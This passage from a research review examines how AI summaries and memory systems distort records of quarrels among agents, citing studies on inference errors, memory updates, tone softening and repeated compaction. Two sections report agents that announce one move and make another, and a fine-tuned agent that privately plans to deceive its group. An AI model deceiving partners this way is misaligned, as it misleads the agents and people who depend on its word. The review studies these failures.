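Some errors in summaries are guesses that fit the conversation. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) named this error circumstantial inference, a conclusion that the dialogue hints at but gives no direct evidence for. In one dialogue, Peyton asks Cameron for a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary called Peyton a daughter. Peyton may well be one, but Cameron could also say "honey" to a partner.

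They draw their explanation from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. People who know each other leave out what both already know, and the summarizer guesses what is missing. The guess is often right and sometimes useful. A wrong guess matters more on some subjects than on others. Wrongly inferring from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes is more serious than wrongly inferring that two people are related.

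The study compared GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, two language models from 2023, with older and smaller models trained specifically to summarize. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained something inconsistent with the dialogue, whereas earlier research had found inconsistencies in under 5% of GPT-3's news summaries. Circumstantial inference made up about 38% of the two language models' errors but only 1% of the errors of BART, one of the older models. In 58% of their reference errors, the language models credited information or a statement to the wrong source. BART did so in 5% of its reference errors, and in the rest it confused what a pronoun or noun referred to.

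The figures for circumstantial inference and wrong sources are shares of errors, not of summaries, and the models are several generations old, so the study is weak evidence of how often current summarizers make these errors. BART's summaries more often contained bad grammar or faulty logic, which a reader has some chance of noticing, while the language models' errors were fluent and plausible. The invented explanations that Ramnath and colleagues found in 2026 are similar.

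A quarrel gives a summarizer many hints from which to infer events. Suppose a log shows that Ben visited the store at night and that 25 units were missing the next morning. "Ben took 25 units" is a reasonable suspicion, but once it is in the summary, a later reader can't distinguish it from an observed withdrawal. Ferracane and colleagues also found summaries that took sarcasm and jokes literally. An agent that joked about draining the store could therefore be recorded as having threatened to do it. Guesses about why an agent acted can also distort the tone, since a summarizer may give the charitable reading.

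### Errors in notes that need updating

In memory systems that store separate notes, a correct note can also become wrong later. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open memory systems at three stages. In extraction, the system picks facts out of a dialogue and stores them. In updating, it changes stored facts when new information arrives. In question answering, a model answers from the notes that the system retrieves. HaluMem has a correct result for each stage, so it can show where an error began, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly scored the final answers.

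One of its examples shows how a wrong name enters memory during extraction. The assistant tells a user that it remembers how the user's friends Linda and Mark supported them. The user thanks it but refers to the friends as Linda and Joseph. The memory system stores the assistant's mistake, Mark, instead of the user's correction, Joseph.

The dialogues involve 20 simulated users, each with about 160,000 tokens of conversation. They contain 14,948 facts to remember and come with 3,467 questions. A longer version adds irrelevant dialogue until each user's history reaches a million tokens. GPT-4o scored the results. For updating, Chen and colleagues define three rates over the same denominator:

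accuracy = correct updates / required updates

hallucination rate = wrong updates / required updates

omission rate = missed updates / required updates

In the water store, a note that says "Ben is 25 units over his limit" should be changed to 20 once he returns 5. If the system leaves the note at 25, it has missed an update, and Ben gets no credit for what he returned. If it changes the figure to 0, it has made a wrong update, and Ada has no reason to ask for the remaining 20.

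The table gives results for the shorter histories as percentages. Mem0 appears twice because it has a second version that also stores links between people and things. Zep offers no way to see what it extracted from a given session.

| System | Facts extracted | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Answers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
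| Mem0 with graph | 43.3 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 62.1 | 0.4 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Zep | – | 47.3 | 0.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |

Every system made under 2% of the required updates wrongly, but that percentage also counts the updates the systems never made. Of every 1,000 required updates, Memobase made 52 correctly and 5 or 6 wrongly and missed the rest, so almost one in ten of the updates it made was wrong. The share is about 7% for Supermemory and below 1% for MemOS. Chen and colleagues trace most missed updates to extraction, where the system failed to store the original fact. If a system never recorded Ben's debt, for example, it can't revise the amount when he repays part of it.

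Wrong content was more common in the notes themselves. No system's notes scored above 62% for accuracy. The benchmark tests how easily false claims get in by having the assistant say things about the user that are close to the truth but false, which the user neither confirms nor denies. MemOS ignored only 45% of these claims on the shorter histories and 29% on the longer ones. Mem0 ignored 88% on the longer histories, but mainly because it had almost stopped storing anything and extracted just 3% of the facts. An accusation that the accused agent doesn't answer resembles these planted claims. A system that stores a lot would be more likely to record the accusation as fact, while one that stores little would be more likely to leave out a real defection.

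On the shorter histories, four of the six systems had the most trouble with facts about relationships, which matter most in a conflict. Supermemory captured 21% of these facts, compared with 32% of facts about a user's personal traits. MemOS, the best performer on most measures, showed no such weakness. Several of the researchers work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, so the system's lead needs independent confirmation. All of the dialogues are between one user and one assistant. In a society, the same systems would have to track relationships among many agents who contradict each other.

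### Why agents' own words are a poor source

A summary that reports every statement correctly will still mislead if the agents misdescribed their own actions. Three studies from 2026 show how this can happen. They provide evidence about the material a summarizer works with, but none measures a summarizer.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent made a private plan, announced a non-binding move to the others and then chose its actual move. The table shows the percentage of final moves that differed from the announcement when all five agents ran on the same model.

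| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: friends split a restaurant bill | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol bar: going out pays only if under half go | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Tragedy of the commons: a lake collapses if overfished | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma: one player must bear a cost for all | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public goods: players pay into a shared pool | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
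| Weakest link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

No model was honest or dishonest throughout, so a summarizer couldn't correct for a partner's unreliability by knowing which model the partner runs on. The rate of broken announcements also changed during play. In the diner's dilemma, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second.

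A mismatch between what an agent announces and what it does isn't always a defection. In the diner's dilemma, everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do. The GPT-5.2 agents defected by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but cooperated by ordering the cheap one, and earned an average of 2.99.

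If a summarizer recorded these announcements as actions, the error that Ramnath and colleagues call viewpoint distortion, it would get about 97% of the GPT-5.2 agents' moves wrong, and the record would show cooperation where nearly everyone had defected. It would also get about 98% of the Llama agents' moves wrong, but there the record would show defection by agents who had cooperated. In the weakest-link game, Claude's agents always did what they announced, so the same error would not misstate their moves. The damage depends on how often agents do what they announce, as well as on how often the summarizer makes the error.

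After each round, the agents saw everyone's real moves and wrote a short assessment of each partner with a trust score from 1 to 5. They could read these assessments before planning the next round. The scores did not reliably show who had cooperated. The Llama agents gave each other an average of 1.07 in the diner's dilemma, although almost all of them had ordered the cheap dish. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, everyone kept ordering the expensive dish, but trust rose to about 4 because the agents had started to announce it honestly. A summary that keeps only "low trust" or "reliable partner" would preserve a judgment about honesty, which a later reader could easily mistake for one about cooperation.

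Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems. The games are short, and an announcement about the next move is a weaker commitment than Ben's promise for a whole season.

Agents can also misname an act that is in plain view. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let them apologize, and then asked for their next moves. Option A was defection and Option B was cooperation. In one trial with Claude Opus 4.8, an agent that had just defected apologized and proposed that both "cooperate with OptionA". Its partner agreed that they should both play Option A and "settle into cooperation", and both then defected. A summarizer that relied on the messages would report that the two had made peace and kept to their agreement. Ufeoshi and colleagues present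 the exchange as an illustration and say that such examples can't show how common the mistake is.

Their figures on apologies are systematic, however, and they show that the reliability of a natural inference like "Ben apologized, so Ben must have done something wrong" depends on the model. When the agents also knew about one earlier round, GPT-5.5's apology rate was 95 percentage points higher after it defected against a cooperator than after it cooperated with a defector. Mistral Large 3's rate was 11 points lower. Without that history, Mistral apologized in every trial of both kinds. If a summary drops the moves and keeps the apology, a reader could identify the culprit fairly well among GPT-5.5 agents but would often blame the victim among Mistral agents.

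Deliberate deception makes what agents say even less reliable. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI assistants. One version learned that users mostly want to exploit others. They then placed one agent with this training among four agents that otherwise managed a shared resource sustainably. None of the 15 groups lasted the full 12 simulated months, and in every run the added agent privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. When the added agent had learned that users mostly want to help, 14 of 15 groups survived. If the exploitative agent carried out its plan in conversation, a summary of the group's discussions would repeat its claims to the agents it meant to deceive, unless the summarizer could check them against a separate log of what each agent took.

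## Whether summaries soften conflict, and whether safety training is the cause

A summary can get the names, events and order right and still describe a quarrel as milder or more serious than the log supports. Summaries might plausibly make quarrels milder because developers train language models to be polite and avoid causing harm. Whether summaries change the tone of what they condense is a separate question from whether this training is the cause. The evidence on tone comes from summaries of news, interviews, product reviews and parliamentary debates, while the evidence on training comes from survey answers and judgments about people's motives. None of it involves quarrels between AI agents, so applying it to an agent society is an inference.

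### Anger, negativity and fear in news summaries

The largest study of tone is a July 2026 audit of web browsers, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). It collected 41,331 summaries by having the built-in assistants in Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Perplexity's Comet each summarize the same 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets. A classifier labelled every article and summary as negative or not, and GPT-5.2 rated anger and fear in each as absent, moderate or strong.

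Summaries toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and introduced anger in 2.3% of the articles that didn't. The rates have different bases, so the difference between them is meaningless. The table also gives the number of articles behind each rate and the approximate number affected in an average browser.

| | Articles with it | Toned down | Articles without it | Introduced | Toned down for each one introduced |
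|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 8,198 | 56.1% (4,600) | 5,579 | 2.3% (130) | 36 |
| Negativity | 6,759 | 34.8% (2,350) | 7,018 | 8.8% (620) | 4 |
| Fear | 10,693 | 21.2% (2,270) | 3,084 | 11.7% (360) | 6 |

The difference in the rates' bases matters most for fear. The rate of toning down is less than twice the rate of introduction, but because more than three quarters of the articles expressed fear, summaries toned it down six times as often as they introduced it. A drop from strong to moderate anger counts as toning down, but a rise from moderate to strong isn't counted in either rate.

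Summaries toned down anger at similar rates on every topic, but their effect on fear varied. On the topics closest to a conflict record, they introduced fear at slightly higher rates than they reduced it. For immigration, they introduced fear in 22% of the articles without it and reduced it in 17% of those with it. The figures were 20% and 18% for conflicts in the Middle East, and 18% and 17% for crime. None of these three differences is statistically significant. On elections, summaries from the same browsers introduced fear in only 8% of the articles without it and reduced it in 30% of those with it.

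To find out why some summaries became harsher, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but became fearful in all three browsers' summaries, and 159 neutral articles that became negative in all three. The summaries mostly stated a criticism or threat directly and dropped the hedges and context around it, rather than inventing anything. One article spent 20 paragraphs on a proposal to send Americans "dividend checks", with quotations from both sides, and the summaries opened with the claim that the checks would almost certainly never come. Another article began with a fire that was under control, and its summaries began with the fire breaking out. A summary of a quarrel could make it seem harsher in the same way, by keeping "Ada accused Ben of theft" and dropping her later remark that she might have been too quick.

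The labels are imperfect. On a sample of 100 texts, they agreed with a human annotator 80% of the time for anger, 74% for fear and 85% for negativity. The audit also compares whole articles with shorter summaries, which have fewer places where a rater could find anger.

### Shifts in both directions

Older models changed tone less consistently. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of cases, an unweighted mean across the four models and two datasets. A retitled conference version of the study gives different figures.

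The next table shows the most common changes as percentages of all summaries, with the range across the four models.

| Change of label | Interviews | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 8.9–13.1 | 2.8–6.9 |
| Neutral to negative | 7.3–8.6 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Positive to neutral | 1.9–2.4 | 6.2–21.2 |
| Neutral to positive | 2.0–2.9 | 1.6–2.6 |

These figures all have the same base, so they can be compared directly. In the interviews, models made negative material neutral only slightly more often than they made neutral material negative. The browser results look more one-sided. About 17% of all news summaries dropped their article's negativity, and 4 or 5% added some. The difference could come from newer models, the browsers' own instructions or the kind of text.

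In the reviews, the most common change was the loss of praise. Most product reviews are favourable, so there was probably more praise to lose, but the result still doesn't fit a simple tendency to make everything sound nicer. In an agent society, the same loss could turn "Ben gave Ada half his water during the drought" into "Ben and Ada exchanged water". Ben would then lose credit for a generous act, and a later breach would count more against him.

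### When a summary drops one side of a debate

A summary can also soften a dispute by leaving out most of the opposition. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) measured this in European Parliament debates from 2006 to 2008. Each debate concerned a proposal with numbered provisions. A model classified which arguments supported or attacked each provision, both in the debate and in summaries of it by two Anthropic models, the smaller Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Sonnet.

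The method gives each provision a strength between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that support and opposition balance. Every argument from a speech starts with a strength of 0.2. Two supporting arguments of strengths a and b combine to a + b − ab, and attacking arguments combine in the same way. If S is the total support and A the total attack, then:

strength of a provision = 0.5 + (S − A) / 2

Suppose three arguments support a provision and six attack it. The combined support S is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488, and the combined attack A is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 0.738. The provision's strength is therefore about 0.375, which indicates net opposition. If a summary keeps all three supporting arguments but only one attack, A falls to 0.2 and the strength rises to about 0.644. A reader of the summary would conclude that speakers mostly favoured the provision.

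A provision calling for a programme of better regulation to continue changed in a similar way. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. (The real values also depend on arguments that support or attack other arguments.) Sonnet's summary contained six attacking arguments, while Haiku's contained one, that the proposal might worsen inequality by supporting large companies. Haiku's also described an apparent consensus about investment and competitiveness. Across the seven provisions that Cunningham and colleagues list from this debate, strengths ranged from 0.47 to 0.60 in the original and from 0.82 to 1.00 in Haiku's summary.

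The study scored only two debates, and the model that classified the arguments matched human labels on 68% of test pairs. One of the study's measures is very strict, because a provision that moves from 0.50 to 0.52 counts as changing sides. But the loss of five out of six attacks is plain from the summaries themselves. In the water store, the equivalent would be a summary that includes three agents' satisfaction with the sharing rules but reduces a long list of complaints about Ben to "Ada raised a concern".

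### Why milder words need not mean missing facts

Summaries can soften blame as well as tone. The browser audit measured only emotional tone, which can change independently of the facts. The lines below describe Ben's breach in the water store.

| | Facts kept | Facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Calm wording | "Ben took 25 against a limit of 10." | "There was tension over water." |
| Angry wording | "Ben shamelessly plundered the store, taking 25 against a limit of 10." | "Ben is a greedy thief." |

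A rater scoring anger would give both calm lines a low score, but Ada can learn who broke the rule and by how much only from the first. Even that line slightly understates the breach, because Ben had already used up his 10 units. The angry lines differ in the same way. An agent deciding whether to trust Ben with the store needs the information in the left-hand column much more than the tone.

The browsers provide some evidence that a summary can tone down anger and still be accurate. GPT-5.5 checked every sentence of each summary against the source article. Edge toned down anger most often, in 73% of angry articles, and was also the most accurate, with 88.3% of its sentences fully supported. The corresponding figures were 53% and 76.6% for Chrome, and 42% and 83.4% for Comet. But this check covers only what a summary states. A sentence like "There was tension over water" would count as fully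 supported, so the accuracy figures don't measure how many facts the summaries left out.

A calm summary can also keep the facts but obscure who was to blame. Xia and colleagues examined 880 sentences from 90 summaries by hand and found that the most common kind of inaccuracy was wrong attribution, with 51 of 163 cases. Often the summarizer had combined two people's statements, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". A summary of a quarrel can combine people's actions in the same way. "Ben and Ada both took more than they should have" is calm, but it treats a breach and the response to it as equal offences.

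Edge's summaries sometimes gave the topic of a claim without the claim itself. Comet's summary of one article included the claim that it was misleading to blame Donald Trump for something, while Edge's said that the article discussed whether he was responsible. This may be a reasonable way to keep a browser neutral when it summarizes news. But in a record of conflict between agents, "the agents discussed whether Ben had exceeded his limit" leaves open a question that can be answered from the event log.

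Sometimes a summary should record an agent's anger, because it is evidence of what the agent may do next. If Ada shouted that she would never share water with Ben again, a summary can change "shouted" to "said" and keep the rest. This preserves the warning without adopting her view of Ben. An agent that reads only "Ada disagreed with Ben" has less reason to expect retaliation.

### What training does to survey answers

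To build a chat model, developers first train a base model to predict a huge amount of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. Safety training is the part of post-training that discourages harmful or offensive answers. If it also taught models to describe people's conduct charitably, they might do the same when summarizing quarrels.

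A study from August 2026 supports the first half of that idea. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models 406 multiple-choice questions from surveys of people's values and decisions. The models answered in the role of respondents with given backgrounds, and the researchers compared the answers with those of real people. They ordered each question's options from least to most benevolent and calculated:

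benevolence bias = the sum over all options of (i / N) × (model's share − people's share)

N is the number of options, i is an option's place in the order, and each share is the fraction of answers that went to that option. Suppose a question has four options, and the model picks the kindest one 10 percentage points more often than people do and the second kindest 10 points less often. The bias is 0.10 × (1 − 0.75), or 0.025. The average bias in the study was 0.027, about the same as in this example.

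To find where the bias came from, Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, at five sizes. Tuning raised the bias at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, most of all at 32 billion, and lowered it slightly at 3 billion. This is good evidence that post-training can make a model's answers kinder, but weaker evidence about safety training in particular, because instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer questions, follow formats and adopt an assistant's manner.

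The bias was also smallest in the categories that matter most for a conflict record. It averaged about 0.005 for benevolent interpretation across the 23 models in the results table (18 according to the text), and 0.001 for emotional softening. By comparison, it averaged 0.059 for answers that make a person look socially acceptable and 0.066 for avoiding harm. A model may therefore prefer harmless choices without describing other people's conflicts more gently.

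Li and colleagues caution that multiple-choice results may not apply to free writing. Three models showed the most bias when they answered as themselves, less when they played a respondent, and least when they predicted what a respondent would choose. A summarizer reports on other agents' conduct, which is closer to predicting than to answering for itself. If the pattern carries over, summaries would contain less of this bias than the survey answers do.

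### How models judge motives

Summaries of a quarrel often include or suggest a reason why someone acted, so a tendency to see good motives could make a deliberate breach look like an accident. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, November 2026) compared how models and people explain one act. In the scenario, a physician named Dr Bauer learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services he never provided. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Models and people rated twelve statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 to 6. The human ratings came from earlier samples of 125 and 742 participants.

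When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did and his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. It also rated his wish to harm Dr Schmitt 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, including when he kept quiet. Four commercial Claude models showed a similar pattern.

The difference was larger when people and models answered in their own words. In a parallel story about an insurance employee, between 8.5 and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. But when Wu and Shi added one sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a motive in 55 to 93% of its answers. When they added an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead, it did so in at most 7%. A log of a real quarrel usually contains reasons for resentment,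 so a summarizer may be much more likely to infer malice from it than from the original story.

Dr Bauer is also a poor stand-in for Ben, because Dr Bauer exposes wrongdoing, whereas Ben is accused of it. Participants did not rate the motives of Dr Schmitt, who committed the wrongdoing. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on every motive, including duty and concern for others. A summarizer that behaved similarly might soften its account of Ada exposing Ben's withdrawal without doing the same for Ben, and it could make Ben's conduct look worse.

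Wu and Shi also tested whether the model detects malice but does not report it, as it might if safety training had taught it not to accuse people. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate how strongly a model represents something from its internal activity. They fitted a probe for each motive on short texts that state the motive openly. They then compared the probe's reading with the model's own rating on a common scale, where 1 marks texts that state the motive and 0 marks texts that state its opposite.

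| Motive | Report to the clinic: internal reading / rating | Report to the authorities: internal reading / rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm | 0.10 / −0.02 | 0.16 / 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 / −0.15 | −0.15 / −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 / 1.18 | 0.66 / 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.75 |

For the two selfish or hostile motives, the differences between Gemma's ratings and the internal readings were small enough to be due to chance, so there was no sign of unreported malice. For the two good motives, its ratings were clearly higher than the internal readings.

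This counts against one version of the safety-training hypothesis, that the model detects malice and suppresses it. Safety training could still have weakened the internal signal itself, so Wu and Shi ran the base version of Gemma on the same scenario. Its internal reading for a wish to harm was no higher than the tuned model's, so post-training doesn't seem to have caused the missing malice in this case. The base model's ratings were too compressed to compare, differing by only about half a point between texts stating a motive and texts stating its opposite, while the tuned model's differed by more than two points. The surplus virtue could still come from post-training. These results come from one model of modest size, and a probe can miss information that the model stores in another form.

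### Other explanations for a milder tone

Neither study of training tested summaries, and several simpler explanations could account for the change of tone in the news.

A neutral style of summarizing fits most of the browser results. Summaries were more neutral than the original for 34.9% of articles that favoured Democrats and 41.2% of those that favoured Republicans, as well as 33.3% of articles hostile to Democrats and 22.6% of those hostile to Republicans. Of the 2,305 most vividly written articles, 78.0% became less engaging when summarized. If the browsers mainly tended to soften criticism, we would expect them to remove it and keep praise, but they didn't follow that pattern. Xia and colleagues suggest that criticism of Republicans was kept more often because it was often the whole substance of an article, which a summary can't easily remove. In an agent society, a long dispute about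 one broken promise might remain in a summary for the same reason.

This style may come from training on ordinary examples of summaries rather than on safety data. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 mostly older systems. It counted a summary as framed if it presented the event through a particular interpretation. For example, a human-written summary stated that shops in South Africa had sold donkey and water buffalo meat as burgers and sausages, while a model's version described a growing scandal. Models with extra training on BBC summaries produced framed summaries roughly 8 to 19 percentage points less often than their counterparts without it. The extra training taught the models the style of BBC summaries and had nothing to do with safety.

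The same study weakens the claim that post-training always produces neutral summaries. GPT-4, Claude and Llama models often framed events more than the human-written summaries did, especially in political news. The study measured only whether a summary was framed, not whether the framing made it milder or harsher than its source. Three language models labelled the summaries, and Pastorino and Moosavi adjusted the resulting rates using 320 summaries that an expert had labelled.

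Shortening could explain some of the loss of emotional words, but probably not all of it. A shorter text has room for fewer words of every kind, so anger and fear should fall by similar amounts, yet in the browser audit anger fell far more often. This may be because anger tends to appear in quotations and commentary, which a summary can drop, while fear often comes from the events themselves. Length also correlated only weakly with framing in Pastorino and Moosavi's data (0.19, or less than 4% of the variation). Shortening can even harden a text by removing its hedges, as happened in the articles that became more fearful.

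The wording of the prompt could matter a great deal. The earlier CONPACT tests showed that adding one instruction could change how many constraints a summary kept, and an instruction to be neutral could presumably change its tone. Users don't normally see all the instructions a browser gives its model. Edge introduced its summary as "neutral" instead of the usual "concise" in 3.5% of cases, more often for articles that favoured Republicans (6.6%) than for those that favoured Democrats (1.9%). This may reflect hidden instructions or a habit of the model. But opposition can disappear even when the prompt doesn't ask for calm. Cunningham and colleagues asked only for a comprehensive summary in complete paragraphs, and Haiku still kept just one attack on the provision.

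Finally, results differ between models. Haiku and Sonnet received the same debate and the same prompt, but one kept six attacks and the other kept one. Both come from a developer that gives its models safety training, so the presence of that training can't explain the difference, though Sonnet's larger size or a longer summary might. In the older study, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini changed the tone of 34.5% of reviews, while the other three models changed 14.5 to 16.0%. The gap between Edge and Comet on anger is harder to interpret because the two browsers may differ in their models, instructions and summary lengths.

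Of these explanations, a neutral style best fits the news results, because it would remove both praise and anger. Safety training could also contribute. Xia and colleagues say their data can't identify the mechanism, and they list safety policies among the things future audits should test.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A direct test would have a base model and a tuned version of it summarize the same conflict logs within the same length limit, then score the summaries separately on facts, blame and tone. Any difference between the two versions would come from post-training. Isolating the effect of safety training would require a third version, tuned to follow instructions on ordinary tasks but without any safety data.

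The experimenters would write the logs themselves so that they know what happened. In some, Ben would take the 25 units by accident. In others, he would tell Cal his plan beforehand, and in the rest, his intention would be impossible to determine. They need all three kinds because a model that always wrote "accidentally" would be right about the first but would soften the other two. They would also include friendly logs, in which agents share water or forgive debts, to test whether the model understates generosity as well as conflict.

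Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompt for every version would begin with the same few example logs and their summaries. The examples should include both calm and heated summaries, or they would push every version toward one tone. A pilot would have to confirm that the base model can write a usable summary, because Wu and Shi gave their base model four example ratings and its answers still covered too narrow a range to be useful.

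All summaries would have the same length, perhaps 60 words, and a second round at 120 words would show how much of any softening comes from shortening. If a summary came out too long, the experimenters should generate another one, because cutting off the end could remove Ben's apology and make the record harsher.

Three separate scores would then keep the effects apart:

| Summary, where the log shows a deliberate breach | Facts | Blame | Tone |
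|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben deliberately took 25 against a limit of 10." | Kept | Matches the log | Calm |
| "Ben accidentally took 25 against a limit of 10." | Kept | Softer than the log | Calm |
| "There was tension over water." | Lost | Softer than the log | Calm |
| "Ben is a greedy thief who always cheats." | Lost | Harder than the log | Angry |

The fact score would use a checklist of promises, amounts, consent, order, apologies and repayments. For blame, judges would compare the summary with the log and record whether the summary was softer or harder. Other judges would rate the tone without seeing the log, so that knowing what Ben did couldn't influence them.

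Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Safety training | The version with safety training softens blame more than the version without it, while friendly logs keep their warmth |
| Neutral style | Quarrels and friendly logs both lose emotion, with or without safety training |
| Shortening | All versions soften at 60 words and do so much less at 120 |
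| Prompt wording | Results change with the prompt while the model stays the same |
| Model family | Versions at the same stage of training differ between families |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Safety training might soften blame while a neutral style removes anger, and a single positivity score would combine the two effects.

The experiment would need a large but practical number of logs. Suppose the version without safety training softens blame in 30% of its summaries and the version with it in 40%. With a separate set of logs for each version, about 350 logs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same logs for all versions would probably reduce the number needed. Ten summaries of one log would not count as ten logs, because whatever made that log easy or hard to condense would affect all ten.

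The main test should use a single round of summarizing, since repeated rewriting can change the tone further. It should also score the summaries before testing how an agent reacts to them, because an agent may read hostility into a long memory even when its wording is neutral.

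## What happens when summaries are rewritten and passed on

When an agent runs for weeks, it compacts its history repeatedly, and small losses add up because each summary builds on the last. Losses also add up when agents gossip, because each listener stores a summary of another agent's summary. Researchers have studied repeated rewriting using facts about a user, puzzles, and texts that models pass down a chain. None of these studies followed a conflict record, so applying their findings to one is an inference.

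### How small losses add up

Suppose that an event in the summary has probability r of surviving each rewrite, and that the rewrites are independent of each other. The probability that it survives n rewrites is then:

survival = rⁿ

If r is 0.9, an event has about a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites.

| Chance of surviving one rewrite | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
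| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

In a test of a single compaction, a summarizer that keeps 90% of events looks nearly as good as one that keeps 99%. After 20 rewrites, the first has kept 12% of the events and the second 82%.

Two events that explain each other may also disappear from summaries at different rates. In the invented water store, Cal took 14 units with Ada's consent. Suppose each rewrite keeps the withdrawal with probability 0.98, because it changed the stock, and keeps the consent with probability 0.9. After ten rewrites, the summary has a 28% chance of containing both and a 53% chance of containing only the withdrawal. The most likely summary therefore makes a permitted act look like a defection, even though the summarizer never wrote anything false.

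### Where the formula fails

Real rewrites aren't independent. A summarizer may copy a line under a fixed heading such as "Agreements" word for word every time while it rephrases everything around it. Suppose half of the events are in stable lines that survive each rewrite 99% of the time, and the other half are in lines that survive 80% of the time. The first rewrite keeps 89.5% of events on average, so the formula gives 33% left after ten rewrites. In fact, 51% would be left, mostly in the stable lines.

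The risk can also grow over time. In the cosmetics-brand case from Zhu and colleagues, the running summary kept the fact for about 30 sessions before the length limit removed it. An estimate of r from those sessions alone would have been 100%.

An error in a summary can survive rewriting as easily as a correct line does. If a rewrite turns "Ben took 25 units" into "Cal took 25 units", the next summarizer has no reason to doubt the line and no log to check it against. Suppose each rewrite has a 3% chance of introducing such an error into a line, and no later rewrite corrects it. After ten rewrites, the line has a 26% chance of being wrong.

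### What fifty sessions do to a memory

Zhu and colleagues measured these losses with AgingBench, a benchmark in which a simulated user tells an assistant facts about themselves, all within the first eight sessions. After 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, they checked whether the memory still contained a sample of eight facts per history. The table shows the percentage of sampled facts missing, averaged over 18 histories (12 for Claude Haiku 4.5).

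| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running summary, rewritten every session | 88 | 56 | 22 | 60 |
| Latest session in full, older ones in a summary | 88 | 97 | 30 | 88 |
| Notebook that the model edits itself | 76 | 9 | 17 | 1 |
| Mem0, which extracts separate facts | 10 | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| LightMem, which extracts separate facts | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
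| SimpleMem, which extracts separate facts | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Search over the raw conversations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of summary lost the most, and using a newer model didn't reliably reduce the loss. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost far more than Haiku 4.5 in both kinds of summary, although it kept almost everything when it used a notebook. Both kinds of summary had a strict length limit, while the notebook had none.

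Some of these facts never got into memory, so the table mixes losses at the first writing with losses from rewriting. Accuracy on questions about the facts helps to separate the two. An agent using Claude Haiku 5.5 and a summary of older sessions answered 91% correctly after session 8 and 8% after session 50. If we treat accuracy as the share of facts that survived and assume a constant rate of loss, about 94.4% of the remaining facts survived each session. With a notebook, the same model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 92%, which corresponds to about 99.9% surviving each session. The difference is less than six percentage points per session, but it compounded over 42 sessions into most of the gap in final accuracy.

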